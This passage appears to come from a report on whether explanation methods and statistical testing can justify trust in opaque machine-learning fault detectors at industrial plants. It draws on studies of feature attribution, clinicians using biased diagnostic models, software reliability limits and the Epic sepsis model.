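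Explanation methods often disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an accompanying online study, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare an operator from seeing two contradictory explanations, but it would also remove disagreement as a useful warning, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

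Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, still list disagreement between attributions and insensitivity to a model's weights as concerns. They consider attributions useful for triage, debugging and a first audit, but insufficient on their own for establishing how a model reached its output. The survey mainly covers mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace the computation inside a network. This could eventually provide better explanations, but they warn that some of the internal features researchers extract may be illusory and that the traced pathways may cover only part of the computation.

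### Why the same credits can hide different behaviour

Even with a correctly calculated attribution, an operator may be unable to predict what the detector will do next. The table compares the two-sensor detector with another detector whose readings receive the same credits.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither reading | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pressure only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Temperature only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
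| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Credit for pressure** | **0.4** | **0.4** |
| **Credit for temperature** | **0.3** | **0.3** |

Suppose the operator increases the coolant flow and the temperature returns to normal while the pressure stays high. Detector A's score falls to 0.3 and detector B's falls to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, A's alarm stops and B's continues, a difference nobody could have predicted from the credits.

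Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose credits add up to the change in the score and which treat inputs separately when the model does. For flexible models such as most neural networks, a person who sees only the credits may do no better than random guessing at whether a higher reading would raise or lower the score. Increasing a reading that has a positive credit can lower the score, and a reading with a credit of zero can still affect it. For example, a reading that raises the score by 0.3 when added first and lowers it by 0.3 when added second gets a credit of zero.

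The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still give useful hints about many real detectors. However, the team also found failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. It proposes instead changing one reading in small steps and recalculating the model's score each time. A single recalculation with normal temperature would have distinguished detector A from detector B. Engineers need to choose realistic changes, though, because a detector may respond strangely to a combination of readings that the plant could never produce. In a closed vessel, for example, pressure and temperature rise together.

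Readings that rise together also make rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Stable" means that the ranking survives retraining, and "complete" means that it ranks every pair of inputs without ties. For example, engineers can train two equally accurate detectors on the same data from different random starting points, and one may rely more on pressure while the other relies more on temperature. The ranking must then change between the detectors, rank the two inputs as tied, or be wrong about one of the detectors.

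The team found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. It recommends training at least 25 models, averaging their credits and declaring a tie when two inputs are too close to separate. With *M* models, the test is:

*z* = average difference in credit / (standard deviation of the difference / √*M*)

If pressure leads temperature by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across 25 models, *z* is 1. This is below 1.96, so the two count as tied.

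This result matters a great deal to an investigator who treats the ranking of inputs as a fact about the reactor, because retraining the detector on the same data could reverse the conclusion that pressure was the main warning sign. It matters less to an operator with one frozen detector, because that detector's overall ranking will not change. Averaging the rankings of 25 models solves the investigator's problem, but the average describes the models as a group and may not match the one that raised the alarm.

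### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Explanations would be most valuable if they revealed that a detector had learned the wrong thing. Researchers call an input spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with what the model is supposed to recognise. For example, one model learned to detect hip fractures partly from the type of scanner.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on shortcuts: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Explanations could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them and chose the right images to check, but they were much less reliable for the blur. Some attributions also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it, which could raise a false suspicion.

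The team then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. When participants knew nothing about the shortcut, the median rating for the faulty models was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. Among participants who had been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating was 2 with only one kind of explanation, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance.

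A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed a new way to compare explanation methods and argued that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Whether explanations can reveal these shortcuts therefore remains unsettled. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

The images and dog breeds are not close to plant data, and Adebayo and Muelly's team says its findings may not carry over to time series. But the same mechanism could easily appear in a plant. Suppose technicians tested most of the failed valves in the training records on one test rig, whose gauge reads slightly low. The classifier may learn to recognise the rig instead of the faults. SHAP would attribute the classifier's scores to "actuator pressure", as an engineer would expect from a good detector. Like the blurred background, the shortcut is hidden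 inside an input that looks legitimate. An engineer could check for it by adding the gauge's error to records from healthy valves and seeing whether their scores rose, but only if they already suspected the rig.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and instead use interpretable models, which people can read and check directly. One of her reasons is that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with a model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

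Rudin's other main claim is that interpretable and opaque models often differ little in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables, although many engineers assume that an interpretable model must perform worse. Her best-known example is a model with a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences. It predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by American courts. She proposed that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

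One reasonable reply to the logical argument is that an incomplete explanation can still be good enough for a narrow purpose, such as pointing an operator to a broken gauge. But accepting this reply means giving up on using the explanation to check the model as a whole.

Readable models are less accurate on some kinds of data. Barez and colleagues discuss concept bottleneck models, which must base their output on concepts that people named in advance. These models lose accuracy if the concepts leave out something important. Newer versions recover it by also using other information, but people can't read that information. Hofmann and colleagues describe a similar problem in crimping. Commercial monitoring systems compare areas under the force curve with fixed limits, which any operator can understand, but they raise false alarms over harmless variations and miss subtle defects. However, engineers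 set those limits by hand, so this is not evidence against readable models that learn from data.

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerned structured data, so it does not rule out opaque models being better at recognising images or raw sound. Temperatures, pressures and closing times are much closer to her examples.

A readable rule may not be sensible, but people can criticize it. Toti also looked for precursors of safety events during turnaround, the work done on an aircraft between flights. One rule predicts an event when a flight departs on time for an airport such as Catania, Palermo or Cagliari, with a confidence of 0.614. Punctuality is unlikely to be dangerous in itself. The rule might reflect rushed work at those airports, or staff who report more events. A safety manager who reads the rule can investigate why it holds, whereas an opaque model could use the same pattern without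 anyone knowing.

### Readable rules for ethylene oxidation

*Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* compares learned rules with opaque models on the same process that the imaginary plant uses. Published reports of real ethylene oxide accidents do not include detailed instrument data, so the team used a commercial process simulator. They ran 125 simulations of each failure and recorded the instrument readings at 11 moments, from 2 to 100 seconds after the failure began.

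The main comparison used six failures that no single sensor reveals directly:

- no ethylene in the supply
- flow controller set too low
- temperature controller set too low
- leak before the compressor
- low cooling-water pressure
- cooling-water outlet valve stuck closed

By default, the team used 75 runs of each failure, kept a fifth of them for validation and gave the models the readings from six seconds after the failure. The learning program searched for a small set of if-then rules, each with a probability, that fitted the examples well. It penalized longer rules, so it added a condition only if the improvement in fit outweighed the penalty.

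The next table shows three of the rules that the program learned from readings taken after 20 seconds.

| Predicted failure | Condition |
|---|---|
| No ethylene in the supply | Pressure after the compressor has fallen by at least 3 bar |
| Leak before the compressor | Measured flow is unchanged, but the gas entering the heat exchanger is hotter |
| Cooling-water outlet valve stuck closed | Measured temperature is between 165 and 166 °C |

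An engineer can criticise these rules without knowing machine learning. The leak rule is plausible, because a compressor that receives gas at a lower pressure may have to compress it more, which makes it hotter. The stuck-valve rule is much more doubtful. If the valve stays closed, the temperature will probably continue to rise, and the rule will stop applying once the temperature passes 166 °C. An instrument error of two degrees could also stop it from applying. The rule seems to describe how hot the simulated gas was after 20 seconds, which is of little use in a real plant, where nobody knows when the failure began.

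The team itself sorted another set of its rules into obvious, insightful and misleading ones. It could do this only because the rules were readable, and in an opaque model the misleading patterns would have stayed hidden.

The team measured accuracy by the area under the curve of recall against the false-alarm rate. This is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen run with a failure higher than a randomly chosen run without it, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows averages over the failures. The best opaque model in each row combined many decision trees.

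| Task | Learned rules | Best opaque model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six failures, realistic sensors | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Ten failures, realistic sensors | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Six failures, two sensors only | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Six failures, all simulated variables | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The rules did slightly better with the sensors that a real plant would have, and the tree models did better when they could use every variable in the simulation. This supports Rudin's view that a readable model need not be less accurate, although it also shows that the best type of model depends on the data. Making the opaque models readable led to a larger loss of performance. When the team limited one tree model to a depth of four, its average score fell by about 0.1.

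The lead of 0.03 is not reliable. With 75 runs per failure, each validation set had only about 15 examples of each failure. Training the rule learner on 125 runs instead of 75 lowered its score from 0.92 to 0.87, a bigger change than the gap between the rules and the best opaque model. The rules also performed unevenly, scoring 0.82 on the hardest of the six failures.

The simulation also assumed that only one failure happened at a time, and the rules could recognise only failures included in training. Nearly all the runs contained a failure, so the results do not show how many false alarms the rules would raise during months of normal operation. The Munich distillation experiments showed that real equipment is noisier and fails more gradually than simulated equipment. The study is good evidence that engineers should try a readable model before buying an opaque one, but it does not show that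 these rules are ready for use.

### What clinicians did with a biased model's explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. It can lead a person to act on a wrong alarm despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because no alarm sounded. Explanations normally accompany an alarm, so they can help only with the first kind of error. In the valve example, five of the 970 valves with no alarm were bad. The software could explain every low score too, but nobody is likely to read 970 explanations to find five mistakes.

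In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect people from bad advice. They recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states for an online experiment. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased model.

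University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that assigned a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another that associated excess weight with heart failure. Half of the clinicians also received heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density or body fat.

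| Advice shown | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by only 2.3 points. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the improvement could be due to chance, but a moderate benefit is also possible. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

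The figures also give a rough idea of how much bad advice a hospital could tolerate. If a share *b* of the advice is biased and the rest is standard, the average effect with heatmaps is:

4.4 × (1 − *b*) − 9.1 × *b*

This falls to zero when *b* is about 33%, or about 20% without heatmaps. The estimates are too imprecise to use as limits, but they illustrate that a model can help on average while seriously misleading clinicians about one group of patients.

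These heatmaps were probably faithful enough to reveal the problem, since they highlighted bones and fat instead of lungs. The difficulty was in how people used them. Jabbour explained that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, so many may not have been looking for this kind of mistake. The dog-breed study suggests that training might help, although warning participants was enough with only one kind of explanation.

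### Separating real help from extra confidence

Other medical studies had similar results. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might have come from looking at the scan again, because the surgeons saw the three versions in a fixed order.

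The review also describes studies in which explanations improved how people felt about a model. In an experiment with 118 non-experts, counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different output, raised understanding, trust and satisfaction more than two other methods. In a survey, 97 clinicians rated maps made with GradCAM highly for understanding and trust. Greater trust is useful when the model is right, but these ratings don't show whether people would distrust it when it was wrong.

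Explanations improved accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. But the researchers showed participants only correct advice, a limitation they acknowledge, so anyone who followed the advice blindly would have scored perfectly. The study shows that explanations can persuade people to accept good advice, which is valuable, but it didn't test whether they help people reject bad advice.

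A plant could easily make the same mistake when testing a new display. In the invented example below, half the alarms indicate real faults, and operators accept or reject each alarm.

| Display | Real faults accepted | False alarms accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Explanation A | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| Explanation B | 85% | 20% | 82.5% |

Explanation A only makes operators more confident, so they accept more alarms, both real and false. Explanation B helps them tell real alarms from false ones. If the plant tested the explanations only on real faults, A would look better.

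The hospital results may not transfer directly to control rooms. A clinician can compare the AI's advice with a patient history, a physical examination and laboratory results. An operator may have little except the instrument readings that the detector has already used, which makes a wrong alarm harder to spot. Operators may also have received so many false alarms that they are more inclined to ignore the detector than to obey it. An explanation that increased their confidence might then help, if most of the remaining alarms were real. The alarm-filtering experiment at the simulated formaldehyde plant doesn't settle this, because it compared different sets of alarms rather than different explanations.

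An explanation is more likely to help if it leads the operator to evidence that the detector did not use. If the explanation attributes a valve's high score mostly to actuator pressure, the display could prompt the operator to check a second gauge. If the two gauges disagree, the operator has a reason to doubt the alarm. Without such a check, the operator mostly has to judge whether the explanation sounds plausible, and it can sound plausible even when the detector relied on a faulty gauge or a learned shortcut.

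Plants can also test whether staff use the content of an explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the credits among the inputs in ten cases and showed physicians the faulty explanations without saying they were faulty. A plant could do the same in a simulator, making a valve's high score seem to come from the outdoor temperature instead of its closing time. If operators accepted these alarms as readily as alarms with real explanations, the credits would be giving them confidence without helping them find mistakes.

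## Can testing justify trust in a detector nobody can inspect?

An operator who can't find a detector's mistakes by reading its explanations can still count them by testing it. Medicine has long judged treatments by their results in this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. An operator might likewise reasonably rely on an opaque detector that has a good record on cases like those it will be used on.

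### Trusting a record instead of an explanation

A convincing explanation can also mislead people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Someone who insists on an explanation may therefore choose a plausible theory that produces poor results over a more accurate model.

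In philosophy, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply it to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. Under their "computational reliabilism", researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. One success is not enough, because an unreliable process can be lucky. They list four sources of evidence:

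- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the real world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

Each source needs its own justification, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of justifications ends. Durán has since extended the approach to a wider range of algorithms.

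Some of this evidence is harder to get for a trained detector. Engineers can compare a simulation with the equations it is supposed to solve, but the valve classifier has no equations for a failing valve. They could train several different detectors and compare the results, but detectors trained on the same faulty records may all make the same mistake. Trust in the detector therefore depends mostly on tests against real events.

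A good average success rate can also hide a disastrous error. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's objection that a serious mistake can undermine trust in an algorithm even if it barely changes the success rate. A detector that recognises 999 small leaks and misses one runaway reaction has a recall of 99.9%, but few operators would call it reliable. Durán defends reliabilism by adding conditions for when users should suspend or revise their trust. A plant could set a separate target for severe events, although it would have the fewest tests for them.

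A detector's test record also applies only to the kind of decision it was tested on. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct under usual care, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. A plant could make the same mistake with its most critical valves. If they rarely fail because crews inspect them often, a detector may correctly give them low risk scores, but this is no reason to inspect them less.

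The comparison with medicine is weaker where engineers understand the physics. Nobody can derive the effect of a new drug from first principles, but engineers can calculate much about how a reactor heats up and use this knowledge to criticise a model before it fails. The argument for relying on results alone is stronger for problems such as confused shift handovers, for which no good theory exists. People's preferences also matter, because a detector's extra accuracy doesn't help if staff ignore the detector. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, point out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes.

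### When a test shares the designers' mistake

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines why Boeing's tests had given no warning.

Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open one panel and stop. To test for metal fatigue, engineers pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's design life, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft failed after about 90,000 flights.

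The test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory, whereas the aircraft was 19 years old and had flown in warm, salty air. Flaws in its bonding let salt water get between the metal sheets, and tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up too quickly for the straps to stop them. Boeing had also driven two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, because its engineers expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine blade. The skin tore safely, as they had predicted, but the test couldn't reveal a danger they hadn't considered.

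Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", an accident caused by a well-founded but wrong belief. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) gives the general reason why tests may not prevent such accidents. An unlimited number of factors might matter, and testers can control only some of them, so they can never be certain that a test is representative. At Fukushima, the same assumption about the largest possible earthquake shaped both the plant's flood defences and the models that regulators used to assess them.

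Engineers can easily repeat this mistake with machine learning if they take training and test data from the same database, such as plant records that contain no restarts.

Downer considers such accidents unavoidable. The Aloha case is imperfect evidence for this because the NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme and the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that caused cracking. Downer also acknowledges an argument that Fukushima's design had fallen behind the best seismology by the time of the accident. But an operator needs only the weaker conclusion that a test covers just the conditions somebody thought to include. Downer adds that these accidents are more likely in highly innovative systems, and that engineers can correct the mistaken belief once an accident exposes it. Companies therefore have good reason to tell each other when a detector misses something.

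### How much can a clean record prove?

Even a perfectly representative test proves little if it is short. Suppose a detector has a probability *p* of missing a real event, and events are independent. Its chance of missing none in *n* events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, engineers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

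If a detector misses nothing in *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. This approximation works well when *n* is above about 30. For ten detections out of ten, the exact bound is 26%, so we can conclude only that recall exceeds about 74%. A single miss raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*, so a detector with one miss needs over 50% more tests to support the same claim.

The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, which engineers use to specify how dependable a safety function has to be. For a function that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, each level sets a range for the probability that it fails when needed. The last column shows how many real demands in a row the function would have to handle correctly to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the least strict end of the range.

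| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The valve classifier described earlier misses 25% of failing valves, so it would not reach even SIL 1. To test a better one, the plant, with 1,000 valves and 20 failures a year, would need a year and a half to collect 30 failing valves, 15 years to collect 300 and 150 years to collect 3,000. These figures are underestimates because a SIL applies to the whole function. If a detector triggers a shutdown, it shares the failure allowance with the sensors and the valve.

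For rarer events, a single site cannot collect enough real demands in any practical time. If a reactor has one dangerous pressure rise every ten years, collecting 30 real demands takes 300 years of operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software but also states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

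### Why more testing brings less and less

Engineers usually fix the faults they find, so a program should improve during testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how slow that improvement can be, using failure data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

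The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. As engineers remove them, the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time.

A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Engineers can be confident in a repaired program only after it has run for a long time without a failure. This matters even more for a detector, because retraining can change its response to every input. If the plant retrains its valve classifier every month, no version builds up a long record. An operator could rerun all the old tests on each new version, but engineers who keep choosing the version that passes will gradually fit the detector to those tests.

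Civil aviation has some of the most demanding targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the target isn't absurdly strict. But demonstrating it would take three billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years.

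In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulated conditions and the method of judging the answers can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all systems, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Following the development practices that the standard recommends for a given SIL does not replace testing. In 2011, specialists still disagreed on what those practices showed about a system's actual reliability.

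### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a detector that did worse outside its developer's tests is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records at many American hospitals, developed the model using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

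The model was a weighted sum of patient data, much like the three-weight valve classifier. Its mathematics was fairly simple, but Epic kept the details secret, so the model was still a black box to most users. In its documents, Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, the same measure used in the ethylene oxide study.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test of the model at a site not involved in building it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The table shows the results at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range.

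| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model raised alerts for 18% of all stays but identified only 33% of the patients with sepsis (its recall). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its precision). Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors. Staff would therefore have had to handle about 38 alerts for each patient who might have been treated sooner because of one.

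The area under the curve was 0.63. Part of the gap between this and Epic's figures arose because the researchers used each patient's highest score over the whole stay. When they tested whether the model could predict sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the area rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair objection about the threshold, but tuning the threshold doesn't change the area under the curve.

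A deeper problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis. Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan investigated this in 2024 using more than 77,000 hospital stays.

| Scores included in the test | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
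| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

A value of 0.53 is barely better than guessing. The model seems to have been good at identifying patients whom doctors were already treating for sepsis, which is of little use as a warning.

Performance also varied between hospitals. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported areas under the curve from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in a single network. STAT News had reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, adopting a more standard definition of sepsis, making the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients. Local training should help, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about another, because the two no longer use quite the same model.

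The first version was useful in at least one emergency department, in Cleveland, where Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 598 patients. Patients whose alerts were visible to doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A weak predictor can still help if it prompts the right person to act, so testing accuracy is not enough to determine whether a detector is worth using.

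A company that buys a detector from a supplier who tested it at three other plants is in much the same position as Epic's customers. It should ask how the supplier defined a failure, whether the inputs reflect what staff already know, and how many alarms the detector raises for each useful warning.

A plant would find the size of the study much harder to copy. The Michigan team had 2,552 cases of sepsis in less than a year, enough to measure recall to within about two percentage points. With 20 failing valves, the margin is about 19 points. Doctors also examine patients regularly, so a missed alert often does no harm, whereas nobody may be checking an idle shutdown valve. But a plant's engineers can deliberately create faults to test the detector, which is a large advantage.

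### Testing on other sites and later years

Engineers can train the classifier on records up to the end of 2024 and test it on records from 2025. This avoids the near-copies that may have inflated the results for the ammonia plant's alarms. This test also shows whether the classifier would have worked through a year of ordinary change at the plant, but not whether it will work with new actuators in 2027.

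To find out whether a detector works at other sites, engineers can leave out one site at a time. With five plants, they train it on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this so that each plant is left out once. They should report the worst result as well as the average. If the detector does well at all five plants, the formula for a clean record applies with *n* = 5, and the detector could still fail at up to 45% of similar plants, however many sensor readings come from those five.

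Engineers also need to check for leakage, which occurs when a model uses information that it would not have in service or that already reveals the answer. The antibiotic orders are one example. At the ethylene oxide plant, the classifier's maintenance history might include an order for spare parts that a technician placed after noticing a sticky valve. Engineers can record when each input became available and rebuild the data as they stood at the time of the prediction. They can also leave out each suspicious input in turn. If recall falls from 75% to 30% without the parts orders, most of the detector's correct detections depended on what technicians already knew. These checks can expose a leak but can't prove that there are none, because a reading that seems unrelated may carry the same information.

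### Silent trials and deliberate faults

In a silent trial, the detector runs on live data but staff don't see its alarms. Engineers can count its false alarms in real conditions and compare the detector with existing practice. Because nobody acts on the alarms, they don't prompt repairs that would distort the labels.

Suppose the plant already flags any valve that took more than 12 seconds to close at its last test. During a one-year trial, 20 valves fail. The detector flags six that the 12-second rule missed, and the rule flags two that the detector missed. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen about 29% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the detector is better. Stronger evidence would require a longer trial or a joint trial with other plants.

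A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alarms. The plant must also decide what to do if the detector flags something dangerous during the trial. It can appoint an engineer outside the operating team to see the most serious alarms and step in if necessary, and exclude those cases from the comparison.

Introducing faults deliberately can provide many more tests. Technicians might restrict the air supply to a spare valve, loosen a fitting or add an error to recorded data. Three hundred such tests could take weeks instead of 15 years. But 300 repeats of the same restricted air supply are not 300 independent demands. They measure precisely how well the detector recognises that one fault, but may reveal nothing about how well it recognises corrosion. An artificial fault may also be easier to recognise than a natural one that develops over months.

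To reduce the risk of shared assumptions, a separate team should choose the faults and keep them secret from the developers. Maintenance technicians would be good members, since they have seen valves fail in ways that data scientists may not imagine. The team would still miss a fault that nobody has thought of, such as the joined cracks on the Aloha aircraft.

### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

Tests before use cannot cover everything, so engineers can add a run-time check that warns when the detector receives data unlike its training data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on monitoring models in service. It explains that the correct answers are often unavailable once a model is in use, so monitors track changes in the inputs and predictions instead.

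The detector's score does not reliably show whether an input resembles its training data. Hazards Forum's *AI workshop*, an account of a meeting at an HSE site, warns that models trained on few samples can be "highly confident and very wrong".

One common check measures how far a set of readings lies from the training data, taking into account how the readings normally move together. For two readings that are *u* and *v* standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is:

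*D*² = (*u*² − 2ρ*uv* + *v*²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose reactor pressure and temperature have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, *D*² is 4.2. If pressure is two above and temperature two below, *D*² is 80, although each reading is just as far from its own average. If the readings are normally distributed, only one pair in a thousand would have a *D*² above 13.8, so the software would accept the first pair and withhold the score for the second.

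This check shows only that the inputs are unusual. Like the population stability index, it would miss the change of ethylene supply described earlier. It could also go off at every restart, so the plant should count how often staff have to manage without a score. A detector with 95% recall that can't assess a third of the valves will catch fewer than two-thirds of all failures.

### Does the detector fail when other barriers do?

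A moderately accurate detector could be enough if another barrier catches what it misses. Suppose a machine-learning leak detector and a conventional gas alarm each miss 10% of leaks. If their failures were independent, only 1% of leaks would go undetected by both. But some leaks may be hard for both to detect, perhaps because strong wind disperses the gas, so the actual figure could be higher.

| | Share of leaks | Each one misses | Both miss |
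|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leaks | 80% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Difficult leaks | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| **All leaks** | **100%** | **10%** | **3.25%** |

Leaks missed by both systems would be more than three times as common as the simple multiplication predicts, even though nothing connects the two. Shared sensors, power supplies or maintenance crews would make this worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using separately designed programs improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, similarly argues that regulators' assumptions about backup systems lead to imperfect predictions of performance.

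Engineers can list everything the two systems share and test them together on the same events, but small tests are not very informative. If both systems miss the same 3.25% of leaks, there is still a 37% chance that 30 joint tests will show no joint failure. It is usually more convincing to choose a second barrier that works on a different principle, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure without any sensor or software.

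### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Someone still has to decide whether this evidence is enough. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people responsible for a computer system can't assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Hazardous industries usually set out the justification for using a system in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

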